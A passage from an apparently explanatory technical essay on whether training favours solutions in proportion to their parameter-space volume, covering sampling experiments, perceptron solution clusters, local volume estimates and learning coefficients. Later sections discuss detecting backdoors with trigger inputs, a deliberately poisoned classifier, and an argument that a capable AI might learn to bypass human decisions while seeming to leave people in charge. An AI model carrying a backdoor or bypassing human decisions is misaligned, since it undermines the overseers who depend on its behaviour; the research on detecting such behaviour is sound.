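| Electronic properties of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |
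| Predicting a spiral pattern | 250 | about 1 million | No clear difference |

Yang and colleagues trained networks with SGD, except in the last task, where Adam worked much better. They tuned the learning rate and the number of examples per update, so an obviously poor choice of these settings does not explain the results.

They checked the digit result with a different simulation, in which the weights move like particles with a little random thermal motion and the training loss acts as the energy. Test accuracy slowly rose towards the 76 per cent they had predicted from the random walk. Accuracy also rose over time among networks with training losses between 0.04 and 0.041, so the improvement did not come only from a falling loss.

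The advantage of typical networks over SGD-trained ones shrank as width increased. In the spiral prediction task, it was visible with 30 neurons per layer and gone with 1,000. For house prices, it had almost disappeared at 100 neurons. Yang and colleagues conclude that good solutions fill more of the parameter space than bad ones at low training loss, which supports the first half of the volume hypothesis. But their results in narrow networks count against the second half, because SGD found worse solutions than typical ones there.

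*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* extends this comparison to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises, and reports that typical networks have a larger advantage in this case. The paper compares gradient descent to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes glass, because the network can get stuck in a poor solution before it reaches a typical one.

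### What happens as the data grow

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the amount of data explains why guess and check had favoured SGD while Yang and colleagues' simulations favoured typical networks. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

Their networks had weights of +1 or −1, so the solution set was finite but far too large to list. The base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 151,862 weights. For each case, they ran the Wang–Landau algorithm in several overlapping ranges of accuracy at once. The longest run took 645 hours.

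The table compares the most common test accuracy among interpolators with the average accuracy of trained networks. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training images in every update, while SGD uses a tenth or a sixth of them. The three numbers in each cell are for 30, 300 and 600 training images.

| Images and network | Random sampling: accuracy (%) | Lead of full-batch gradient descent (points) | Lead of SGD (points) |
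|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

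Every lead shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight of the twelve leads shrank and four grew slightly. The increases may be noise, because the accuracy of trained networks varied by up to several points between runs. The smallest lead at 600 images was 5.4 points.

Gradient descent's lead narrowed partly because it was measured in percentage points, which leave less room for a difference as both methods improve. The ratio of error rates did not fall consistently. For the base network on MNIST, a typical interpolator made 1.7 times as many errors as a network trained by full-batch gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

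The test accuracies of random interpolators also became more concentrated around the most common value as the data grew. The number of interpolators falls steeply on both sides of that value, so networks that score several points above it are still very rare. Typical solutions moved closer to trained ones in accuracy, but training still did not select solutions in proportion to their volume.

### How the results fit together

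The amount of data explains only part of the disagreement. In Yang and colleagues' digit experiment, which used 250 training images, typical networks beat gradient descent by 8 points. Pakman and colleagues used 300 images of the same kind and found that gradient descent led by 6.5 to 16.6 points. On the spiral task, typical networks still did better with only 40 training examples.

Width is a likely reason. Yang and colleagues' digit network had 362 parameters, about 200 times fewer than Pakman and colleagues' smallest network. Its typical solutions were somewhat better than that network's, but its trained solutions were much worse. Small networks can be hard to train well even if they have good solutions. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network generalised well when trained on 400 images, so it had good weight settings that SGD missed when there were only a few images. In both their experiments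 and Yang and colleagues', gradient descent improved relative to random sampling as the networks became wider.

The experiments also differed in which networks they counted as solutions. Guess and check accepts any network without training errors, including those that barely get some images right. A training loss of 0.04 is much stricter, since the network must give the right digit a probability of about 96 per cent on a typical training image. The Gaussian process in Mingard's main experiment similarly excludes networks with outputs close to zero. Excluding networks whose decision boundaries run close to the training images may improve the typical solution, which would help explain why random sampling did best with these two methods. Nobody has yet varied the loss tolerance, width and amount of data together to measure how much each contributes.

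The strong version of the hypothesis is therefore a fair approximation in some cases, such as Mingard's wide networks with 10,000 correctly labelled images. It fails when there are only a few dozen images, when many labels are wrong, or when the network is very narrow. The weak version is harder to test because the result depends on how one divides the solution set into regions. Peleg and Hein's results contradict it if one divides the set into networks of high and low accuracy, but it could still hold for some other division.

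### From small networks to language models

None of these sampling methods works for a full language model. A random model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ of getting 100 tokens right. The Wang–Landau algorithm doesn't rely on random guessing, but it has to test the network on all the data at every step. Pakman and colleagues' longest run needed about 970 million steps per walk for a network with 151,862 weights and 600 training images. Language models have billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens.

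The trends in small networks do not show how the comparison would turn out for language models. More data reduced the lead of gradient descent in most of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, while greater width increased it in Peleg and Hein's, and language models have far more data and far greater width. They also do not fit their training text exactly, so the relevant comparison is between models whose loss falls within the same band, and the result could depend on the choice of band.

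Two experiments have come closer to language models, but neither sampled a whole language model. Yang and colleagues describe their polymer task as language modelling because the network's input is chemical formulas written as text. But they kept the pretrained part fixed and sampled only the small network on top that predicts a physical property.

*Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that adds random noise to the weights of a pretrained language model many times, keeps the versions that do best on a task and combines their answers by vote. It then trains a single model to imitate the vote and repeats the process. With the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, the method reached 92.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and beat standard reinforcement learning methods for the same amount of computing. This shows that random search can find useful changes near a pretrained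 model, but not that such changes are typical, because the method starts from pretrained weights and keeps only the best versions.

Accuracy is also a limited measure of how similar two sets of models are. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution set generalises well depends on the test data as well as on the set itself. Mingard's method compares the functions themselves, but only by their outputs on 100 images, which is far too few to compare rare behaviours.

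## Why algorithms can find rare solutions

In many of the sampling experiments, trained networks differ from typical ones, but the reason is hard to find because nobody can map the solution set of a realistic network. Physicists and mathematicians can describe the solution set of a simpler model in detail, the perceptron with weights of +1 or −1. Nearly all its solutions are isolated, with no other solution close by. Simple algorithms still succeed because they find a much rarer kind of solution.

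### Isolated solutions

With ±1 weights, so few students are close to the teacher that usually none of them fits the data. If the teacher has 10,000 weights and labels 5,000 random examples, the expected number of other solutions stays below one until the students differ from the teacher in about 20 weights. To jump from the teacher to the nearest other solution, an algorithm would have to choose among more than 10⁶¹ sets of 20 weights to flip. In a larger network with the same number of examples per weight, the distance to the nearest other solution grows in proportion to the number of weights.

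*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) uses the replica method to show that typical solutions are isolated, like the teacher, and that the teacher differs from them only in its error rate.

Physicists had predicted that almost every solution is also isolated when the labels are random. The first proofs covered the symmetric perceptron, a variant in which the weighted sum for each example must lie within a fixed distance of zero. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (Perkins and Xu, 2021) gave one of these proofs, under an assumption about a particular function. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proved the prediction for the standard perceptron as well. With *N* weights, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions differ from every other solution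 in more than δ*N* weights, where *c* and δ are positive constants that depend on the number of examples per weight.

The theorem holds however few examples there are per weight, whereas in most random problems of this kind, solutions become cut off from each other only when there are many constraints. In the perceptron, every example involves every weight, so changing even one weight shifts the weighted sums for all the examples, and some of those sums are always close to zero.

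### Algorithms that succeed anyway

An isolated solution is hard to find by gradual improvement, because nothing nearby shows that the search is getting close. With random labels, solutions exist up to 0.833 examples per weight. Baldassi and colleagues point to four simple algorithms that find solutions up to limits ranging from 0.69 to 0.75 examples per weight, in a time almost proportional to the size of the network. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) reports that the best proven result is lower, with an algorithm by Jo and Lee that works up to at least 0.327.

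Baldassi and colleagues started a random walk from a solution the algorithms had found, changing one weight at a time and moving only to other solutions. The walk travelled a distance proportional to the number of weights, whereas it could not have left an isolated solution. The algorithms' solutions therefore belonged to large connected clusters.

### Local entropy

The usual replica calculation misses these clusters because it counts every solution equally, and isolated solutions vastly outnumber the rest. Let 𝒩(W, d) be the number of solutions that differ from a solution W in a fraction *d* of the weights. Baldassi and colleagues instead multiplied each solution's contribution to the count by 𝒩(W, d)^y, where *y* controls how strongly the count favours solutions in crowded regions.

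For example, suppose a million solutions each have one neighbour at distance *d*, and a thousand others each have 1,000. With *y* = 0, every solution counts once, so the thousand with more neighbours make up 0.1 per cent of the total. They make up half with *y* = 1 and 99.9 per cent with *y* = 2.

The local entropy measures how crowded the favoured solutions are:

S(d) = (1/N) × average of ln 𝒩(W, d).

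The average is over solutions, weighted as above, and over datasets. In a network with 1,000 weights, a local entropy of 0.05 means there are about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, solutions at that distance.

For typical solutions, the local entropy is never positive at small distances. But when Baldassi and colleagues made *y* as large as their formula allowed, the local entropy at small distances was positive whenever there were fewer than 0.833 examples per weight. It was also close to its maximum, the value it would have if every setting of the weights were a solution. Solutions are therefore extremely dense near the centres of these clusters, although the clusters hold a vanishing share of all solutions.

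Above about 0.77 examples per weight, the formula starts to give impossible results. Baldassi and colleagues conjecture that the large connected structure breaks into separate pieces there, which would explain why the best algorithms stop working at about the same point.

Later work traced the clusters to solutions with a large margin, which put every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary and far from it. Suppose the inputs are +1 or −1 and every example's weighted sum is at least 50 in the right direction. Changing one weight moves each sum by 2, so any 24 weights can change without affecting any answer. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes a nested structure in which solutions with smaller margins surround rarer ones with larger margins.

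### Clustered solutions generalise better

When a teacher supplies the labels, clustered solutions have a lower error rate on new inputs than typical solutions. Baldassi and colleagues calculated the error rate for solutions in the densest regions, and it closely matched that of solutions found by one of the simple algorithms. A vote among all the solutions is even more accurate.

The teacher is the only perfect solution, and it is isolated. Solutions in dense regions are more accurate than most isolated ones, but an algorithm that finds them will miss the teacher. How common a solution is, how easily an algorithm reaches it and how well it generalises are separate properties.

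Baldassi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in multilayer networks with ±1 weights trained on handwritten digits. These networks fitted all the training images and had a test error as low as 1.25 per cent. Their solutions belonged to large, dense clusters, and a random walk through a cluster led to solutions that generalised less well than the one it started from.

Adding parameters does not necessarily make the typical solution good. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* discusses a two-layer network that learns from a perceptron teacher. The first layer is random and fixed, and the weights in the second are ±1. If the network is too narrow, no setting of the weights fits the data. At intermediate widths, solutions exist, but the tested algorithms cannot find them. Beyond a certain width, a large connected cluster of solutions appears and learning becomes easy. Even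 then, most solutions are isolated and generalise poorly.

### An algorithm that provably reaches a cluster

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that a large cluster of solutions exists when there are few enough examples per weight. A cluster contains every solution that can be reached from a given one by changing one weight at a time, with each step also being a solution. The large cluster includes two solutions that differ in every weight for the symmetric perceptron, and in nearly every weight for the standard one.

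Their algorithm reaches this cluster in a number of steps proportional to *N*². For the standard perceptron, it first sets a large block of weights arbitrarily and calculates a running total for each example. It then gives each weight in the next block the sign that would raise the total for most examples. In later rounds, it sets smaller and smaller blocks and considers only the examples with the lowest totals.

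The algorithm also shows why its solutions are connected. Changing one weight in the arbitrary first block and running the votes again gives a new solution, and Abbe and colleagues link it to the old one through other solutions. Repeating this can change the whole first block, which contains nearly all the weights when examples are few. Such a cluster makes up at most a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions, by Gong and Li's theorem.

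This leaves open whether an algorithm might sometimes find an isolated solution as well. An algorithm is stable if its output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with a probability of at most about 84 per cent. If the algorithm nearly always finds some solution, that solution is almost never isolated.

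Li and Schoenbach proved a stronger result for online algorithms, which fix the weights one at a time and cannot change them later. When choosing a weight, the algorithm has access to that weight's input in every example, but not to the later inputs. Near the end, the weights already fixed can lead to at most one isolated solution, because two solutions that differed only in the last few weights would be close together. To reach it, the algorithm would have to get every remaining weight right without access to the later inputs. As the network grows, the algorithm's chance of doing so falls to zero, even with unlimited computing time.

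### The overlap gap property

Researchers also use the distances between solutions to show that some problems are hard for whole classes of algorithms. A problem has the overlap gap property if every pair of solutions is either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance.

Suppose any two solutions agree on either more than 95 per cent of the weights or fewer than 70 per cent, even when some of the examples in their datasets differ. If we replace the examples one by one until the whole dataset is new, the last dataset is unrelated to the first, so its solution will agree with the original on fewer than 70 per cent of the weights. A stable algorithm changes only a few weights after each replacement, so at some point its answer would have to agree with the original on between 70 and 95 per cent. No solution does, so the algorithm must fail to solve at least one of the datasets.

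*Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) applies a version of this argument to several solutions at once and shows that stable algorithms fail where the gap exists, however long they run.

Typical solutions of the ±1 perceptron have a gap of this kind around them, which helps explain why algorithms fail to find them. The rare clusters have no such gap, because they contain solutions at every intermediate distance. An algorithm's success therefore depends on whether any solutions form a connected path, even if they are a tiny minority.

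The gap does not stop every algorithm. Gong and Li mention random systems of linear equations whose unknowns are bits, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly even when groups of solutions are far apart. This method solves for the unknowns algebraically instead of moving gradually towards a solution.

### Continuous weights and two-layer networks

Most neural networks, however, have continuous weights. In the ordinary perceptron, continuous weights make the solution set convex, so no solution is cut off from the rest. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, made the problem harder by allowing each example to be slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, which makes the solution set larger but no longer convex.

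In a replica calculation, typical solutions had other solutions around them at every distance. Wide, flat regions, where large changes to the weights leave the training data correctly classified, were still rare. Common algorithms tended to end up in these regions when they existed, and solutions there generalised better. In the model with ±1 weights, no tested algorithm worked beyond the point where the wide regions broke up. With continuous weights, the algorithms continued to find solutions, apparently almost until none were left. Rare regions therefore seem to affect which solution an algorithm finds even when it could succeed without them.

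*Generative diffusion for perceptron problems* (2025) finds a similar contrast for a sampling method that builds up a random solution gradually. The method can draw typical solutions with continuous weights as long as replica symmetry holds, but it never can with ±1 weights.

*Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) examines a two-layer network with 1,000 trainable continuous weights and random labels. Gradient descent stopped finding solutions at about 1.8 examples per weight, although solutions exist up to about 2.65. Just below 1.8, the solutions it found lay on "spikes" that stuck out from a narrow central region. A general sampling method that started on a spike stayed near it. Winding paths of low loss connected the spikes, but the loss rose along the direct route between them.

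With only 0.2 examples per weight, the sampler no longer got stuck and the barriers on direct routes disappeared at low loss. This suggests that solutions are much easier to reach when a network has many more weights than examples. It does not show that gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to their volume, and Chen and El Alaoui found that it can fail to do so even for linear classifiers.

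### One solution in a billion

Suppose a network has 10¹⁵ isolated solutions and a cluster of one million others. The cluster holds one solution in a billion, so a Gibbs learner would almost never return a solution from it. A training algorithm biased toward the cluster might end there in 99.9 per cent of runs. Clustered solutions would then be about a billion times more common among training results than in the solution set. This factor is called enrichment.

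If 99 per cent of the isolated solutions and none of the clustered ones are safe, the safe fraction of the solution set is 99 per cent, but only about one run in 1,000 produces a safe model. If 1 per cent of the isolated solutions and all of the clustered ones are safe, the safe fraction is 1 per cent, but more than 99.9 per cent of runs produce a safe model. The isolated and clustered solutions occupy the same volumes in both cases, so volume alone does not determine whether training favours safe models.

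The better test accuracy of clustered solutions does not show that they are safe either. Local entropy counts neighbours that fit the training data, regardless of what they do on other inputs. In the controller example, functions A and C both fit the data, but only C causes the accident. If the solutions that compute C form a denser cluster than those that compute A, an algorithm biased towards dense regions will favour C.

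## Measuring how much parameter space a trained network occupies

Even when the solution set is too large to sample, researchers can estimate the size of the region around one trained network where parameters produce nearly the same behavior. The network's local volume is the probability that a random draw from the base measure lands in that region.

### From distances to a volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the initialisation distribution as the base measure. They change the weights of a trained network and allow an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to 0.01 nats between the old and new outputs. At that limit, the changed network gives the original network's outputs a probability about 1 per cent lower, on geometric average, than the original network does. The comparison needs a set of inputs but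 no correct answers.

The estimator picks a random direction in parameter space and finds how far the weights can move that way before the divergence reaches the limit. This distance is the radius *r* of the region in that direction. If the base measure were uniform, the volume would be

V = B × average of rᴺ,

where *N* is the number of weights and B is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *N* dimensions. With two weights, this is the formula for an area, π times the average of r².

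For a Gaussian initialisation, Scherlis and Belrose replace rᴺ with an integral of the Gaussian density along the line. This keeps the volume finite even if some weights have no effect, such as those connected to a pixel that is blank in every test image. The region contains only networks connected to the original by a straight path of similar behaviour, so it leaves out any that can be reached only by a winding path, like the paths Zambon and colleagues found between solutions of a two-layer network.

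### Why the simple estimate is far too small

In high dimensions, rare directions account for nearly all of the average. With 1,000 weights, a direction with twice the radius of another contributes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times as much. A sample of a few hundred or a few thousand directions will almost certainly miss these rare directions.

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, extending 1 unit from the centre along half of them and 10 units along the other half. Its true volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times B, the volume of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has a small component along every axis, so the short axes limit how far it extends, and nearly every radius is about 1.407. The estimate from these radii is 1.407¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸, times B, which is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵². With a million weights and the same proportions, the factor would be about 10^352,000.

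Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by preconditioning, which means sampling more often from directions in which the region is long, then correcting for the uneven sampling. In the ellipsoid, stretching the sampled directions tenfold along the long axes would make every sample give the exact volume. For a real network, they need to guess which directions are long. The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, and a small average suggests that changing the weight has little effect.

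The estimator is correct on average across samples, so it is rarely much too high. The chance of overestimating the volume by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. So if two ways of preconditioning give different answers, the larger one is almost certainly closer to the truth. In a small network with 4,810 weights, preconditioning with a separate curvature for each weight gave much larger estimates than random directions did. Surprisingly, using the full matrix of curvatures barely helped.

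### A language model and a badly generalising image network

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of about 10^(−360,000,000). That is about as likely as correctly guessing a randomly chosen atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

This number depends heavily on the tolerance. Raising the tolerance tenfold increased the measured volume by about *N*/2 orders of magnitude, or roughly 15 million orders of magnitude for this model. The number also depends on the inputs, which were 20 pieces of text totaling 10,926 tokens.

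The logarithm of the volume can also measure complexity, because it gives the number of bits needed to specify the region. For Pythia 31M, this is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, which is more than it would take to list the weights as 32-bit numbers. So either the volume estimate is still much too small, or training has moved the weights to values that are very unlikely under the initialisation distribution.

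Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally on CIFAR10 and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new ones. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume because the conflicting goal slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps, its volume fell below the normal network's, around when its performance on new images became clearly worse.

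The difference was visible on held-out images and even on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. This matters for safety because it suggests that a developer could detect some kinds of bad generalisation without having the inputs on which the network fails. However, the evidence is a single comparison, and the developer would also need a normal network for reference.

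### Good solutions can have small volumes too

A small volume can also be a sign of better generalisation. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volume of the region around a network in which the training loss stays below a threshold. Like Scherlis and Belrose, they found that training on additional wrong labels led to smaller regions. They then trained networks on additional correct labels and measured all the volumes using the loss on the original, smaller dataset.

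In one experiment, networks trained on 60 handwritten digits were about 67.5 per cent accurate on test images, while networks trained on all 60,000 digits were 97.7 per cent accurate. Both kinds fitted the 60 digits, but the more accurate networks had much smaller volumes, probably because extra labels constrain the weights further, whether the labels are right or wrong. If so, a small volume may indicate that a network has learned something more than the data require, but not whether that is good or bad.

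Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in grokking. As a network learned arithmetic with remainders, its volume shrank steadily while its training loss hardly changed and its test accuracy rose sharply. When they kept the data fixed and changed only the optimiser, however, networks with larger volumes were usually more accurate. It therefore makes most sense to compare volumes between networks trained on the same data.

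### How fast the volume shrinks

The local volume depends on an arbitrary tolerance. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, instead studies how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Let V(c) be the volume of the weights near a solution whose average loss on the data distribution is at most *c* above the solution's own. For small *c*,

V(c) ~ c^λ,

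leaving out a constant and sometimes a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of the complexity of one trained network.

They illustrate it with two weights, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the weights within tolerance *c* form a disc of area π*c*, so λ is 1. If the loss is x²y⁴, it is zero along both axes and rises very slowly near them, and λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region by a factor of 10,000 but the second by a factor of only about ten. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precision.

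If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks usually have a lower λ because many changes to their weights leave the loss the same. The volumes Scherlis and Belrose measured shrank at the maximum rate of *N*/2. Perhaps this is because they required the network to keep the same outputs rather than the same loss, or because the Gaussian limits how much the flat directions add to the volume.

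### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate λ with a random walk that starts at the trained weights. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, adds random noise and pulls the weights slightly back towards the start. If the solution has a low λ, the walk can wander without raising the loss much. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

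where *n* is the number of training examples and β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the walk prefers low loss. The theory recommends β = 1/ln *n*.

The formula works because the walk should visit each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to e^(−nβc), where *c* is the excess loss at that setting. If the volume grows as c^λ, the average excess loss is exactly λ/(nβ). With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average increase of 0.001 in the loss gives a λ of about 72.

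Mathematicians know the exact λ for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) provides exact values for models with two parameters. Exact values are also known for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without activation functions. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched these values in networks with up to 100 million weights. Ordinary networks have no known values to check against, so Lau and colleagues use their estimates only to compare similar networks. In an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower λ and better test accuracy.

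In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five versions of the random walk on deep linear networks. The basic version consistently underestimated λ at the solutions with the most flat directions, and two adaptive versions overestimated it at solutions with fewer. Existing proofs that such walks sample correctly require that the gradient not grow too quickly, which is false even for deep linear networks. On a small language model, the basic version could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning. One adaptive version was more consistent and failed visibly when its steps were too large.

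### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

The coefficient also determines how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against simplicity. This learner multiplies each model's base measure by e^(−nL), where L is the model's average loss on the *n* training examples, whereas the Gibbs learner rejects every model that does not fit the data.

Consider a region whose best solution has loss L and coefficient λ. Weights with a loss more than about 1/*n* above L contribute little, and the volume of the rest is about (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy,

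F = nL + λ ln n.

The learner is most likely to pick a model from the region with the lowest free energy. As the number of examples grows, the first term, which measures accuracy, grows much faster than the second, which measures simplicity. The learner therefore favors the more accurate region when there are enough examples, but it can favor a simpler one when there are fewer.

Suppose an unsafe solution's loss is 0.00001 higher than the safe one's, and its λ is 5 lower. The table shows how much each difference contributes to the free energy.

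| Training examples | Advantage of the safe solution from lower loss | Advantage of the unsafe solution from lower λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 69.1 | Unsafe solution favoured by a factor of about 10²⁶ |
| 10 million | 100 | 80.6 | Safe solution favoured by a factor of about 10⁸ |

The preference changes at about 7.9 million examples, where n/ln n equals 5/0.00001. The formula omits smaller terms that could shift this point and change the factors.

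If both solutions have the same loss, more data do not help, because the unsafe solution is favoured by a factor of n⁵, which grows from 10³⁰ with a million examples to 10³⁵ with ten million. According to *Patterning* (2026), λ determines which of several algorithms with equal loss the Bayesian learner favours. Functions A and C in the controller example are one such case.

### How simplicity could work against alignment

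Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy to argue that good training data may not be enough for alignment. Intended behaviour may involve many rules, exceptions and moral distinctions, while a shortcut that gives the right answer on most training inputs could be much simpler. Even if only the intended behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss, training on limited data may produce the shortcut instead.

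They also worry about simple patterns in the data that are dangerous to learn. Some strategies, for instance, help achieve almost any goal, so a model may learn them from many different examples. A very capable system might also learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and start to bypass them while appearing to leave people in charge. Compressing a model after training could increase these risks, since it gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

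The argument shows how misalignment could arise, but not how likely it is. It depends on unsafe shortcuts having a lower λ than the intended behaviour, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues judge to be true but have not measured. If the intended behaviour had the lower λ, the same formula would favour it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also acknowledge that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. As evidence that it can behave similarly, they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a simpler solution that generalised and had a low estimated λ, then moved to one that memorised the training problems and had a higher λ. A Bayesian learner would make the same change as its data increased. But the experiment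 shows only that the solutions appeared in the same order, not that training reaches each one with its Bayesian probability.

### Language models and hidden behaviour

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether estimates of λ are meaningful in larger models. The researchers rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how coarse the rounding could be before the loss rose by 0.5 nats. In theory, a model with a higher λ needs finer rounding. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ (R² of about 0.98).

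This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted the number of levels against the training step instead of against λ.

The estimates are also implausible. Urdshals and colleagues obtained values in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they list as a serious problem. The choice of inverse temperature may be part of the reason. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers often use a value other than the theoretical one because the random walk then behaves better. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by an average of 3.3 nats during the walk. An increase that large cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a 28th of its original value, and it is far above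 the tiny tolerances for which the theory defines λ.

Researchers also track λ during training to find moments when a network's internal structure changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this work as preliminary and mostly limited to small networks, although related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have matched changes in λ to known events only after training, and nobody has yet predicted such an event. UK AISI lists as an open question whether λ can predict when a model will become more or less honest.

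The most successful use of local sampling to study hidden behaviour measures how losses on different inputs change together, rather than a volume. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) looked for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. They took a noisy random walk around the trained weights and recorded how the loss on each input changed. The loss on normal inputs rose and fell with the loss on a small set of trusted examples, while the loss on inputs with the trigger moved much more independently.

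For image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of backdoor defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. For language models, it ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one at least 98 per cent of the time. It can flag a backdoor only when the model receives an input with the trigger, so it does not show in advance whether a model has one.

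Keenan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a backdoor must rely on weights that barely affect normal behaviour, or ordinary tests would reveal it. If so, a local volume measured on normal inputs could miss the backdoor, because the region would include many networks in which those weights differ and the backdoor no longer works. Scherlis and Belrose hope their estimator will eventually help detect backdoors and scheming, but their poisoned network was a different case, since it also did worse on ordinary new images.

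### Why one volume does not give a fraction

The fraction of safe models depends on the volumes of all the regions that fit the data, but a local volume measures only one of them. Suppose there is one safe region with a volume of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and each unsafe region is ten billion times smaller, with a volume of 10⁻¹⁰¹⁰. If there are 10²⁰ unsafe regions, their total volume is 10⁻⁹⁹⁰, and only about one model in ten billion is safe.

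In some tasks, training found solutions with smaller volumes than others that also fitted the data. Fan and colleagues suggest that this could be because there are many small regions. Nobody knows how to list all the regions for a large network, and researchers can measure only those around networks they have trained. Any estimate of how common deceptive models are would face the same problem.

Even comparing two regions requires very precise estimates. For a volume of 10^(−360,000,000), an error of one part in a million in the exponent changes the volume by a factor of 10³⁶⁰. Errors may partly cancel between networks with the same architecture, which would make comparisons like the one between the normal and poisoned classifiers more reliable. But Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They suggest checking the estimates against a slower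 method that combines many random walks at different temperatures.

The local learning coefficient has a similar problem. If λ is about 500, a 1 per cent error is 5, which is as large as the difference between the safe and unsafe solutions in the example. With a million training examples, that error would change the estimated odds by a factor of 10³⁰. Two regions with the same λ can also have very different volumes, because λ measures how fast the volume shrinks but not the constant factor in the volume.

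Exact volumes would still give only the probability that a Gibbs learner returns a safe model. Scherlis and Belrose separate the odds for ordinary training into two factors:

odds of a safe model = (safe volume / unsafe volume) × (enrichment of safe models / enrichment of unsafe models).

The volume hypothesis requires the first factor to matter more than the second. The volume around a finished network does not measure enrichment. Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose measuring the region of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This region's share of the initialisation distribution would be almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour.

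## Unsafe behaviour that the training data cannot reveal

More training data usually helps separate good models from bad ones, because bad ones make mistakes on it. But more data of the same kind cannot separate an unsafe model from a safe one if both give the same outputs on every training input.

### Why the odds stay the same

For a Gibbs learner, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model is safe:

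odds after the data = odds before the data × (chance that a safe model fits the data / chance that an unsafe model fits the data).

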